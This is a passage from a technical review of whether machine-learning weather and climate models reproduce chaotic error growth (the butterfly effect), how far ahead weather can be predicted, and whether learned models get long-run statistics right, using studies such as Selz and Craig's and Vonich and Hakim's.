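They also address the main objection to Lorenz's calculation, which is that it combined the equations of two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 spectrum. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many small motions can even make the large-scale motion more predictable.

The real atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. According to Selz and Craig, its energy falls off as k⁻³ at large scales and as k^(−5/3) at scales below about 400 km. By the argument above, returns should diminish mainly below that scale, where many AI models have too little energy.

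The limit cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because viscosity smooths out the tiniest motions. In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue that the limit applies to disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales where viscosity dominates. They also describe the effect as intermittent, mattering more on some days than on others. In *Butterfly effects*, published in Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Zeng similarly reject the idea that a butterfly could cause a tornado, because viscosity would destroy so small a disturbance first.

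The familiar two-week estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is older than Lorenz's calculation. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report based on an early atmospheric model whose errors doubled every five days. They cite more recent simulations that put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

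### Three stages of error growth

Simulations fine enough to represent individual storms suggest how an error moves up the scales. Selz and Craig describe three stages, first proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2007:

1. Tiny errors grow extremely fast where air rises in storms and water vapour condenses. Within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations have unrelated clouds.
2. The differences spread outward through gravity waves and through the air flowing out of the cloud tops. The larger-scale winds and pressures then adjust until they are in balance with the Earth's rotation.
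3. The balanced differences grow within weather systems and eventually reach the scale of the planet.

Ordinary forecasts start at the third stage, with errors in small features already close to saturation and errors in large features big enough to grow directly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors in ensemble forecasts of two winter storms were largest at the longest wavelengths, and concluded that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts even of fairly small features. Selz and Craig estimate that the first two stages become important only when the starting error falls to about a tenth of its present size. A test for the butterfly effect therefore needs far smaller perturbations than forecasters normally use.

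### Six AI models and tiny perturbations

In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran the first test of this question, using Pangu-Weather. The model behaved much like a physics-based one when the initial perturbations were as large as today's uncertainties about the state of the atmosphere. When the perturbations were a thousand times smaller, the errors did not show the expected rapid early growth, a result that would imply weather is predictable indefinitely.

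Selz and Craig's 2026 study extends the test to six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, the version of FourCastNet that uses spherical Fourier operators, and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for large-scale flow with a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, with grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. The 2.5 km grid resolves large storms, and the 80 km grid produces fields about as smooth as those from most of the AI models.

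Each model made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, a day of strong storms over North America. The starting states differed by 0.1% of the normal uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses. To measure how far the forecasts diverged, Selz and Craig used the variance of the 300 hPa wind across the five forecasts, which they call difference kinetic energy. They ran GenCast with the same random numbers in all five forecasts so that its randomness would not hide the effect of the different starting states.

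The AI results fell into two groups. For some models, the group depended on whether they ran on a graphics processor (GPU), as intended, or on an ordinary processor (CPU). The first group included Pangu-Weather and Aurora, as well as FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU. The second included FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast on a GPU, and GraphCast on either.

| Criterion | ICON | First group | Second group |
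|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight decrease | Slightly to strongly accelerated |
| Location of the differences | Where rain falls | Unrelated to rain | Evenly spread noise |
| Correlation with the pattern in ordinary ensembles | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies |
| Scale of the largest differences | Shifts to small scales, then grows | Shifts to larger scales at once | Some shift to small scales, through noise |
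| Share of growth due to air spreading out or converging | More than half | 30–40% | Less than half, varies |
| Limit of predictability | 12–13 days | None | About 15–17 days where clear |

In the 2.5 km version of ICON, the energy of the differences rose by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. After two days, growth in all the models had settled to a doubling time of about a day. The AI models therefore reproduce the third stage of error growth but not the first two.

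To find the limit, Selz and Craig varied the perturbations from 100% to 0.1% of their normal size and ran each model for 45 days, except the 2.5 km version of ICON, which required too much computation. They counted a forecast as useful until the energy of the differences reached a quarter of its saturation level. In ICON, smaller perturbations extended the forecast steadily at first, but the gains shrank once the perturbations fell below 10%. The gains did not shrink in the first group of AI models. Cutting the perturbations a thousandfold reduces their energy a millionfold, or by about 20 doublings, so these models would gain about 20 days, whereas ICON's total range is 12 or 13 days.

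### A limit made by rounding errors

Numerical noise makes some models in the second group appear to have a finite limit. Real differences at small scales should grow until their energy is about twice that of the flow itself, but the differences in these models stopped growing at a tenth of that level or less. On a CPU, the noise disappeared from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and weakened about fivefold in GraphCast. Selz and Craig attribute the noise mainly to the lower numerical precision these models use on GPUs, which causes rounding errors larger than the tiny perturbations.

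The horizon formula explains why noise looks like a limit to predictability. If every step adds a rounding error ν, two runs separate as though their starting difference were e₀ + cν, so reducing e₀ far below cν extends the horizon by almost nothing. The same calculation accounts for the two-day gap between GraphCast's limits, which are 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU. If the energy of the difference between runs doubles daily, a fivefold reduction in noise should add about 2.3 days.

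The experiment rules out several explanations for the missing growth. Smooth fields alone cannot explain it, because the 80 km version of ICON is about as smooth as most of the AI models and still passed most of the tests. GenCast keeps realistic small-scale energy, Aurora learned from forecasts and climate simulations as well as analyses, and NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale flow, but none of these features helped the models reproduce the growth.

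Selz and Craig attribute the missing error growth to the training data. Each analysis differs from the true atmosphere by the normal uncertainty, which is a thousand times the size of the perturbations in the test, so the analyses don't show how tiny differences grow. All the models except GenCast were also trained to minimise an average error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes, and that average hardly changes under such small perturbations. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing growth harms current forecasts, whose errors are far larger. It might matter in rare situations where storms quickly disturb the larger flow, such as outbreaks of thunderstorms over North America.

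### Networks that predict the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a broader explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They argue that the missing error growth and much of the models' skill are both due to coarse-graining, which removes small scales, fast changes or some variables from the data. Their first evidence is that AI models can predict earlier weather from later weather.

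In one experiment, pairs of networks with the same architecture were trained on the same ERA5 data, at 1° resolution with a 24-hour step. One network in each pair predicts the next state, and the other predicts the previous one. When each network was run repeatedly on its own output, the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days with the forward network and 6.5 days with the backward one.

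A numerical solver could not be run backwards in time like this. Reversing time changes the sign of every Lyapunov exponent, so the exponents of Lorenz-63 become 14.57, 0 and −0.91. Errors then grow at 16 times the forward rate and carry the trajectory off the attractor. Diffusion makes the problem worse because it damps a wave of wavenumber k at a rate proportional to k². A reversed solver therefore amplifies the shortest waves fastest and blows up almost at once.

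A network that predicts backwards, however, learns from examples which state usually came before the present one, rather than reversing the equations. All the examples lie on or very near the attractor, and coarse-graining removes the scales where dissipation is strongest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare the remaining data to a random process in which a variable decays towards its mean while noise keeps disturbing it. In the long run, such a process has the same statistics forwards and backwards, so its past is exactly as predictable as its future.

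The forecasts lasted 1.4 times as long as the backcasts, so the weather data are not fully reversible. For winds at 250 hPa, the ratio was 1.91 in the tropics and 1.36 in the northern middle latitudes. This fits the explanation, because condensation and other irreversible processes are stronger in the tropics. Networks trained on PlaSim, a simple global climate model, showed the same regional pattern for two of three variables.

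### Twelve networks on two-scale Lorenz-96

For a controlled test, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the two-scale Lorenz-96 system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same number and size of hidden layers and the same squared-error loss. The networks predicted either forwards or backwards, received either the slow variables or all of them, and used steps of 1, 5 or 10 times the solver's step, with one network for each combination.

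The networks trained on slow variables alone behaved like AI weather models, in that their backcasts were skilful and small perturbations grew at the same moderate rate whatever their size. In the network trained on all the variables with the shortest step, backcasts blew up and small perturbations grew very fast, as in the true system. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of the network trained on the least complete data.

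To explain the difference, the researchers measured how fast a tiny disturbance grows in the slow variables. They repeatedly rescaled the disturbance to keep it small and averaged its growth over a short window. The doubling times in the table use the usual convention that one time unit of this system represents five days of weather.

| Model | Growth exponent of the slow variables | Doubling time in hours | One-step error in the slow variables |
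|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 ± 6.3 | 3.8 | – |
| All variables, 1 solver step | 26.8 ± 6.5 | 3.1 | 0.038 |
| Slow variables only, 1 solver step | 3.05 ± 1.84 | 27 | 0.0056 |
| Slow variables only, 10 solver steps | 2.81 ± 1.59 | 30 | 0.048 |

Without the fast variables, the exponent is about one-eighth of its true value. The networks otherwise had the same design and training loss, so this is strong evidence that removing small scales can remove the rapid growth. In the true system, errors grow at the faster rate only until the errors in the fast variables saturate, after which errors in the slow variables grow more slowly. The smaller exponent therefore does not imply that forecasts should last eight times as long.

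The sevenfold loss of accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the network with all the variables accumulates more error even before any growth. It makes ten errors of 0.038 for each error of 0.048 made by the network in the last row. The ten errors combine to 0.12 if they are independent and 0.38 if they add up, which is 2.5 to 8 times the single error. Much of the gap could therefore come from the difficulty of learning 256 additional fast variables. The full state determines the next one exactly, so a perfect network with all the variables would forecast better than any network without them. Coarse-graining can help only when the model or its starting state is imperfect, as is always the case for weather.

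### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather's four published networks. They ran each network repeatedly on its own output instead of combining the four as usual. As the time step shortened from 24 hours to 1 hour, the length of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 to 2.0 days.

Small perturbations grew slowly in the 24-hour network, at a rate that did not depend on their size. In the one-hour network, the smallest perturbations grew fastest, almost as they do in ICON. The resulting differences between runs grew first at small scales, saturated there, and then spread to larger ones. To rule out rounding noise, the researchers used full single precision throughout and confirmed that runs with no perturbation stayed identical. With lower precision, the differences grew noticeably faster.

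They do not claim that the one-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect. The differences did not always grow fastest where rain fell, and at the smallest scales they ended up with more energy than the ERA5 fields could account for. Part of the growth came from instability near the poles, so they excluded latitudes beyond 60° from the total. They say that separating such instability from learned dynamics requires further study.

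Instability could explain much of the result, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that rollouts of the one-hour network blow up. A network that amplifies its own errors would lose skill early and make small perturbations grow rapidly, even if it had learned nothing about storms.

The Lorenz-96 results give another reason for doubt. All four Pangu-Weather networks learned from fields with the same spatial detail, so only the time step differs. In Lorenz-96, shortening the step tenfold without adding the fast variables only raised the exponent from 2.81 to 3.05. If ERA5 lacks most of the relevant small scales, a shorter step should have had little effect on Pangu-Weather too. ERA5 does contain some small-scale motion, so the comparison is not exact. Applying Bangera and Gupta's amplification ratio to each network would help, but the ratio requires a solver that can stand in for the true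 atmosphere.

### What coarse-graining can explain

The evidence that coarse-graining causes the missing error growth is fairly strong. Networks trained on simulated data from PlaSim and Lorenz-96 also lacked rapid growth, even though those data contain no analysis errors. Analysis errors, to which Selz and Craig attribute the problem, are therefore not necessary for the effect, although they may contribute to it in models trained on real weather.

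Hassanzadeh and colleagues also dispute the other part of Selz and Craig's explanation, that training on average error suppresses rapid error growth. In Lorenz-96, networks trained on squared error did show rapid growth when they were given all the variables. But with complete data, each state has only one possible successor, so there is nothing to average. Averaging matters when hidden variables make the outcome uncertain, and coarse-graining hides variables. The two explanations may therefore describe the same process. PlaSim allows a cleaner test than the atmosphere, since one could train a network on its complete state at every 20-minute step and see whether the rapid growth appears.

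The link to forecast skill is less certain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI models learn the average effect of small-scale processes on large-scale weather without simulating them, and so avoid the rapid error growth those processes cause. This could help explain why about 40 years of data are enough, when an earlier estimate put the requirement for forecasting from similar past states at about 10³⁰ years. The researchers mention that networks also need less data because they fit a smooth map instead of looking for a near-identical past state, and because they can apply what they learn in one region to another.

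Slower error growth probably explains little of the AI models' present lead over the IFS. Both research groups found that, at today's level of starting error, perturbations grow at similar rates in AI and physics-based models. If analyses improved about tenfold, slower error growth would give the AI models a larger advantage, but that advantage would be false wherever the real atmosphere amplifies small errors that the models do not.

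### Four probabilistic models

One might expect AI ensembles to do better, since their training rewards a realistic spread of outcomes. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS ensemble and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM with the IFS ensemble. Each system produced 50 five-day forecasts starting from 26 June 2021, the date Selz and Craig used. The AI models generated their spread from random numbers inside the network, without perturbing the starting states.

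In all four models, the scale with the largest differences increased steadily, as it should. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, three of the models began with less spread than the IFS ensemble but caught up within about 12 hours. GenCast began with about the same spread as the IFS ensemble.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. Their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a wavelength of 400 km, its differences started with less than a tenth of the energy of those in the IFS ensemble and did not catch up. At the first output, the IFS ensemble was saturated and the other three models already had about as much small-scale spread, so they had no room to show rapid growth. The test is therefore weak evidence of how those three would respond to a tiny perturbation. NeuralGCM's result may also reflect its coarse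 1.4° grid and a training loss that left out short waves.

The study gives clearer evidence about how the models move energy between scales. In the IFS ensemble, the smallest scales lost energy over the forecast, and NeuralGCM partly reproduced this. In GenCast and AIFS, those scales gained energy, perhaps because both models use random numbers that are independent at each grid point. FourCastNet 3 uses smoother random fields, and its small-scale energy stayed roughly constant. A model can therefore have a realistic amount of small-scale energy at a given time without reproducing the processes that maintain it.

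### Hindcasts that last a month

Vonich and Hakim, by contrast, suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the lack of rapid error growth in AI models would be realistic. Their evidence comes from forecasts of past weather (hindcasts) made with a version of GraphCast on a 1° grid.

"Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model" tests forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. As in the experiment with 36 dates, it adjusts each starting state in hindsight so that GraphCast's forecast better matches the ERA5 data for the following days. The fit first covers two days, then is extended three days at a time to 14 days. At ten days, the squared-error loss was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and at least 77% lower in every case. The paper also repeats the fit for 61 of the starting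 times with 64-bit numbers and a 32-day window. In those forecasts, the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33.

The fitted forecasts kept about as much variability as ERA5 in most of the variables checked, so smoothing does not explain these scores. The result is also not specific to ERA5, because twelve hindcasts fitted to MERRA-2, a separate reanalysis, improved by at least as much.

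The average adjustment strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other studies suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so the adjustments may include a real correction. Vonich and Hakim cite this pattern as evidence against the worry that the fit merely exploits quirks of the network, as adversarial images do with image classifiers. But adding the average adjustment to an ordinary starting state reduced the loss by only 1–2%, so nearly all the gain came from adjustments specific to each date.

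### A longer limit in the atmosphere or only in the model

Lorenz's limit applies to forecasts whose starting states contain some error, however small. Under his argument, a perfect model with an exact starting state could stay accurate forever, so a starting state that leads to an accurate hindcast does not contradict the limit. Vonich and Hakim define predictability differently, as the time beyond which changes to the starting state no longer improve the hindcast.

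They do have a stronger argument. GraphCast is an imperfect model without small-scale weather, yet it followed the real atmosphere for a month. If small scales strongly disturbed the large-scale flow, one might expect the atmosphere to leave the model's path within two weeks, whatever the starting state. However, hindsight can compensate for such disturbances. With a single growth factor L and one-step errors d₁, d₂ and so on, the rollout error is

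eₙ = Lⁿ(e₀ + d₁/L + d₂/L² + … + dₙ/Lⁿ)

Someone who already knows all the errors up to step N can choose the starting error

e₀ = −(d₁/L + d₂/L² + … + d_N/Lᴺ)

With this starting state, the rollout error is zero at step N. At any earlier step it is −(dₙ₊₁/L + dₙ₊₂/L² + …), and its size is at most ε/(L − 1), where ε is the largest one-step error. A flawed model of a chaotic system can therefore stay close to the data for the whole window, however long, if the computer carries enough digits. Mathematicians call this shadowing. The one-step errors include the effects of missing small scales, so the chosen starting state cancels those too.

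This calculation is a simplification, since the real model has many growing directions, but several of the results match it. Longer windows require more precision. The distance between nearby GraphCast rollouts doubles each day, so an adjustment that corrects an error on day 30 has to be about a billion times smaller than that error. This is too fine for 32-bit numbers, and Vonich and Hakim needed 64-bit numbers for the long windows. In the hindcasts fitted to 14 days, error growth returned to its usual rate after the window ended. In the longer ones, significant skill lasted until day 33, one day after the end of the window. Almost all of the reported skill is therefore agreement with data that the fit had already used.

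Vonich and Hakim also ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 adjusted states to test whether the adjustments help a different model. The largest average reduction in its loss was 21%, at day 4, when GraphCast's loss fell by 62%. If errors grow at a rate of 0.43 per day, as in the IFS ensemble-mean scores for 500 hPa geopotential, these reductions equal about 7 hours of error growth in Pangu-Weather and 27 hours in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of each adjustment, because it takes one input time instead of two and has no input for vertical wind. Even so, most of the benefit seems specific to GraphCast, as it did in the 36-date experiment.

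The hindcasts show that GraphCast can produce month-long sequences of large-scale weather close to those that occurred. They also suggest that unresolved motions disturb the large-scale flow only modestly over a single six-hour step, since shadowing fails if the disturbances are too large. But a modest disturbance that isn't known in advance can ruin a forecast after growing for two weeks.

One could test Vonich and Hakim's interpretation by applying their method to a detailed simulation instead of ERA5. Runs of the simulation with tiny perturbations would show its limit of predictability. If that limit were two weeks and GraphCast could still be fitted to a month of the simulated weather, its success with ERA5 would not be evidence that the real atmosphere's limit is longer.

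## Long-run statistics after the trajectory is lost

A rollout that no longer follows the true trajectory can still show how often the system is in each kind of state. This is why climate simulations can estimate how many hot days a summer will have, even though they cannot predict the weather on a particular day in 2050. The estimate is right only if each kind of state occurs as often in the rollout as in the real system, and a small one-step error does not guarantee that.

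### Wrong at every moment, right on average

Two runs of the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), start from almost equal values. After a few dozen steps they are unrelated and typically differ by 0.5, half the range. Yet each run has a long-run average of 0.5, and 20% of its values are below 0.1.

The invariant measure μ contains all such frequencies. For any set A of states, μ(A) is the share of time that a long trajectory spends in A. The long-run average of any quantity g is its average over the attractor, weighted by μ:

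(1/N) (g(x₁) + … + g(x_N)) → ∫ g dμ  as N → ∞

"Invariant" means that if a large collection of states has these frequencies, it still has them after every state moves forward one step. Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, illustrate this with about a billion Lorenz-63 trajectories that start in a small box. After 50 time units, the states covered the attractor the same way a single trajectory does over 100,000 time units.

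Almost every starting state leads to these frequencies, but a trajectory that starts exactly on an unstable periodic orbit repeats the same loops forever unless something disturbs it, however slightly. Chandramoorthy and Wang computed averages over three such orbits of the Lorenz system. The mean of z was between 23.05 and 23.37, close to the usual 23.67. But the mean of exp(−z²/2), which depends almost entirely on the rare times when z is small, was more than 10¹⁶ times too small.

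A learned model has its own invariant measure, which may differ greatly from the true one. For example, suppose a model of the logistic map has a factor of 3.83 instead of 4. Its predictions are only 4% too low, and its slopes are off by the same percentage. Yet its rollout settles on a cycle of three values, 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. The cycle's average, 0.54, is close to the true average, but the rollout never again falls below 0.1.

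### Ways to compare invariant measures

Averages can mislead, so researchers compare whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the model's states would have to move to match the true distribution. It has the same units as the state and is never smaller than the distance between the means of the two distributions.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) asks whether states from the model resemble true states as much as true states resemble one another. With u and u′ for independent true states, v and v′ for independent model states, and angle brackets for averages,

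MMD² = ⟨κ(u, u′)⟩ + ⟨κ(v, v′)⟩ − 2⟨κ(u, v)⟩

The kernel κ measures how similar two states are. A common choice is κ(u, v) = σ²/(σ² + |u − v|²), which is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for states much further apart than σ. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Even two samples from the true attractor differ slightly by chance, so *Watch your neighbors* computes the MMD between two such samples as a baseline for a perfect model.

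For fluids and other fields, a power spectrum gives the average energy at each wavelength. Spectra remain practical when a state contains thousands of numbers, but two fields with the same spectrum can look very different.

The distribution of states and their spatial spectra don't depend on the order of the states. Shuffling a weather record would leave both unchanged, but the weather would jump at random from one time step to the next. Autocorrelations detect this, because they measure how long states stay correlated with earlier ones. Comparing the model's Lyapunov exponents with the true system's also tests the dynamics.

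### Shadowing

The usual argument for trusting the statistics of an imperfect simulation is shadowing. A true trajectory shadows a rollout if it starts from a slightly different state and stays within a small distance δ of the rollout at every step. For any quantity that changes no faster than the state, the long-run averages over the trajectory and the rollout then differ by at most δ. If the shadowing trajectory is typical, the rollout's statistics are nearly right.

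Chandramoorthy and Wang give an example with the tent map, which doubles numbers between 0 and 1 and sends numbers x between 1 and 2 to 4 − 2x. Suppose the graph of the model is the same tent enlarged by a factor of 1 + s in both directions. The model and the true map soon give unrelated sequences from the same start. But dividing every state of the rollout by 1 + s gives an exact trajectory of the true map, and this trajectory stays close to the rollout forever if s is small.

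Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, prove a shadowing result for learned models under two conditions:

1. The true system is uniformly hyperbolic. At every point of the attractor, any small displacement splits into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, both at rates that stay clear of zero.
2. With high probability, the model closely matches both the true map and its Jacobian at every state that the rollout visits.

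Under these conditions, errors in the shrinking directions die out, and a small change to the true trajectory's starting state can compensate for errors in the growing directions. Vonich and Hakim used the same kind of compensation in their month-long hindcasts, but adjusted the model's starting state instead.

Real systems may not meet these conditions. The logistic map is not uniformly hyperbolic because its slope is zero at x = 0.5, so a model with nearly correct values and slopes can settle on a cycle. Lorenz-63 satisfies only a weaker form of hyperbolicity, and a rigorous check is not feasible for turbulent fluids. The second condition is also hard to verify away from the training data.

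### Atypical shadowing trajectories

Even where shadowing works, the shadowing trajectory may be atypical. Chandramoorthy and Wang tilt the tent map by moving its peak from 1 to 1 + s. A typical trajectory of the tilted map still visits the interval from 0 to 2 evenly, so it spends a share (1 + s)/2 of its time to the left of the peak. Whenever it does, the shadowing trajectory of the original map must be to the left of that map's peak, at 1. With s = 0.1, the shadowing trajectory therefore spends 55% of its time in the left half of the interval and has an average of 0.95, while a typical trajectory of the original map spends 50% of its time there and has an average of 1.

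Shadowing trajectories were also atypical for three other deformations of the tent map, so the simple enlargement seems to be a special case. In the tilted example, the model's statistics are exactly right and only the shadowing trajectory's are wrong. An atypical shadowing trajectory therefore does not prove that a model's statistics are wrong, but it does mean that shadowing cannot be used to prove them right.

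Park and colleagues found a case in which the model's statistics were wrong too. They trained a network on both the values and the slopes of a tent map with small kinks along its sides. The network learned the map fairly accurately, but its Lyapunov exponent was 0.50 instead of the map's 0.32.

### Accurate steps and wrong statistics on Lorenz-63

In their main experiment, Park and colleagues trained neural ODEs on 10,000 states of Lorenz-63, sampled every 0.01 time units. A feedforward network trained with a squared-error loss predicted the rates of change on unseen states with an average error below 5%, but its long rollout did not reproduce the attractor. They then added a penalty on the squared difference between the model's Jacobian and the true one. For comparison, they also trained on 50-step rollouts without this penalty.

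The table compares 50,000-step rollouts with the true system, whose three variables have standard deviations of about 8 to 9. The last column gives the combined error in the three exponents.

| Network | Training | Wasserstein distance | Error in mean state | Error in Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | One step | 18.97 | 15.22 | 9.70 |
| Feedforward | 50-step rollouts | 1.42 | 1.38 | 4.48 |
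| Feedforward | One step and Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Residual | One step | 1.36 | 0.78 | 10.85 |
| Residual | 50-step rollouts | 0.51 | 0.24 | 2.95 |
| Residual | One step and Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Fourier layers | One step | 10.54 | 9.43 | 22.16 |
| Fourier layers | One step and Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Most of the feedforward network's distance of 19.0 came from a shifted mean, as if the rollout had stayed in one part of the state space. The Jacobian penalty reduced the distance to 0.7. The residual network's distribution was reasonable even without the penalty, but its exponents were badly wrong.

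The error was mainly in the contracting direction. One network trained on single steps had Lyapunov exponents of 0.87, 0.009 and −4.82, compared with true values of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. Its largest exponent was nearly correct, so a test of how fast forecasts diverge would have missed the problem. Park and colleagues also tried training data that included states on their way to the attractor, but including them did not correct the statistics.

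The comparison favours the Jacobian penalty because that method received more information about each training state. It used the nine entries of the Lorenz-63 Jacobian, taken from the true equations, in addition to the three numbers otherwise supplied. Rollout training does not need the Jacobian, but in these tests it only partly corrected the contraction.

A model can reproduce the distribution of states and still get the dynamics wrong. Park and colleagues trained a random generative model on about 614,000 Lorenz states. It reproduced the distribution well, but its contracting Lyapunov exponent was wrong, at about −11.8.

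### Matching the invariant measure during training

One can also put the long-run distribution into the loss. Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DySLIM*, start from the requirement that the model's invariant measure should equal the true one. This is not enough to identify a good model, since a model that returns its input unchanged preserves every distribution. They therefore keep an ordinary forecast loss and add two penalties:

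loss = forecast loss + λ₁ MMD²(X₀, X̂ₗ) + λ₂ MMD²(Xₗ, X̂ₗ)

Here X₀ is a batch of true starting states, Xₗ contains the true states l steps later, and X̂ₗ contains the model's states after l steps. All three should have the same distribution, because the true dynamics preserve it. The penalties compare the batches as clouds of points, so each forecast need not match the corresponding true state.

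On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, models trained on gradually longer rollouts often blew up, and models trained with the pushforward trick drifted onto a wrong attractor. Adding the penalties made rollouts more stable and kept them on the correct attractor. On Kolmogorov flow, ordinary models faded towards the average state.

The size of the improvement on Kolmogorov flow depended on how the models were originally trained. For models trained on single steps, the penalties reduced a pointwise Wasserstein distance from 0.162 to 0.056. For models trained with the pushforward trick, this distance hardly changed, from 0.046 to 0.045, but the error in correlations over time fell from 0.037 to 0.007. With the largest batches, the penalties increased training time only from 145 to 146 hours.

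The method trains on short rollouts, but the model's states approach its own invariant measure only after many steps. In principle, a model whose distribution drifts very slowly could therefore incur almost no penalty and still end up with the wrong climate.

### Enforcing dissipation

A simpler requirement is that rollouts stay bounded. Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*, consider systems that satisfy

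½ d|u|²/dt ≤ α − β|u|²

for some constants α ≥ 0 and β > 0. Whenever |u|² is larger than α/β, the right-hand side is negative and the state must shrink. Every trajectory therefore ends up inside a ball with a radius just above √(α/β). For Lorenz-63, with distances measured from the point (0, 0, 38), the inequality holds with α = 1,925 and β = 1, which gives a radius of about 44.

Li and colleagues add random states from a shell around the data and train the model to move them inwards. As a safeguard, a fixed rule pulls the state back whenever it goes far beyond the shell. On Kolmogorov flow, an ordinary model blew up, while the dissipative model returned to the attractor.

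Dissipation prevents blow-up but does not ensure correct statistics, since a model in which all motion dies out is dissipative too. To improve the statistics, Li and colleagues also penalise errors in spatial derivatives. This multiplies the squared error at wavenumber k by up to 1 + k² + k⁴, which gives more weight to errors in short waves.

### DySLIM and neighbourhood training compared

*Watch your neighbors*, published in May 2026, compares DySLIM with its own method of training on clouds of neighbouring states. The two approaches are related because a model that carries the distribution forward correctly on every patch of the attractor also preserves the invariant measure as a whole.

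The three test systems were Lorenz-63, Lorenz-96 with six variables, and a four-variable system in which small errors grow in two directions. The training data contained noise of 1%, 5% or 10% of the signal's standard deviation. To compare long-run distributions, the researchers ran each model and the true equations from 5,000 starting states for 100 Lyapunov times.

| | Ordinary ten-step training | DySLIM | Neighbourhood training |
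|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution, little noise | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Long-run distribution, more noise | Increasingly wrong | Slightly the best | Close to DySLIM |
| Jacobians | Worst | Better | Best |
| Lyapunov exponents, more noise | Worst | Better | Best |

Each method did best on what its loss targets most directly. Ordinary training on short rollouts may be enough for someone who needs only averages from clean data. The experiment used three training runs per setting and chose each method's settings on noise-free validation data, which a real application would not have. The methods' results on long-run distributions are close enough that choosing the settings more realistically could reverse their ranking.

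### Turbulence statistics

Engineers often need the average energy or mixing in a turbulent flow rather than the position of each eddy. Li and colleagues used a neural operator to estimate such statistics for Kolmogorov flow at Reynolds numbers up to 5,000. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and turbulence generally has finer eddies at higher Reynolds numbers. The neural operator had about a tenth of the error of a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, and it was more accurate on every statistic the team studied.

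Yang and Xue (2026), in *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting*, use a stochastic model that generates several frames with one evaluation of the network. They also penalise errors in how the field changes over different time lags, because a loss that scores each frame separately does not constrain correlations over time. The model reproduced energy spectra, kinetic energy and mixing rates better than deterministic neural operators, at a similar speed.

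One of the two tests used a flat slice through a three-dimensional channel flow. Fluid outside the slice affects the flow inside it, so the state of the slice alone does not determine its next state. A stochastic model therefore suits this case.

### Climate emulators

A climate emulator is a learned model that simulates the atmosphere for years or decades. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI models from six groups in a common experiment. The models were trained on ERA5 and simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. Most were trained on no data from after 2014, which left ten years for testing.

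One of them, ACE2.1-ERA5, is a version of the Allen Institute for AI's climate emulator ACE2. It advances six hours at a time, so the simulation took about 67,600 steps and covered at least 3,000 Lyapunov times at the rates usually quoted for the atmosphere. The AI models typically had smaller average biases than CM4, a physics-based model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. However, they had an advantage because they were trained on ERA5, the same data used to evaluate the models.

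One model in the comparison, cBottle, generates snapshots of the atmosphere directly from sea surface temperatures and other inputs, without a rollout. Its developers make successive snapshots similar by correlating the random numbers used to generate them, with a half-life of 24 hours. This method can give a realistic average climate, but the variability of monthly averages depends on the chosen half-life.

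Emulators that do make rollouts can also get the timing wrong. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) examined three ACE2 emulators, trained on either ERA5 or the physical model SHiELD. They largely reproduced the temperature extremes in their training data, including SHiELD's excess of hot days. But in the emulators, the autocorrelation of summer temperatures over land fell below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 11 days in ERA5 and 12 in SHiELD. An emulator could therefore have the right number of hot days but make heatwaves too short. The emulators also lost most of the memory of past rainfall that soil moisture provides.

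### Changed forcing, rare events and dates

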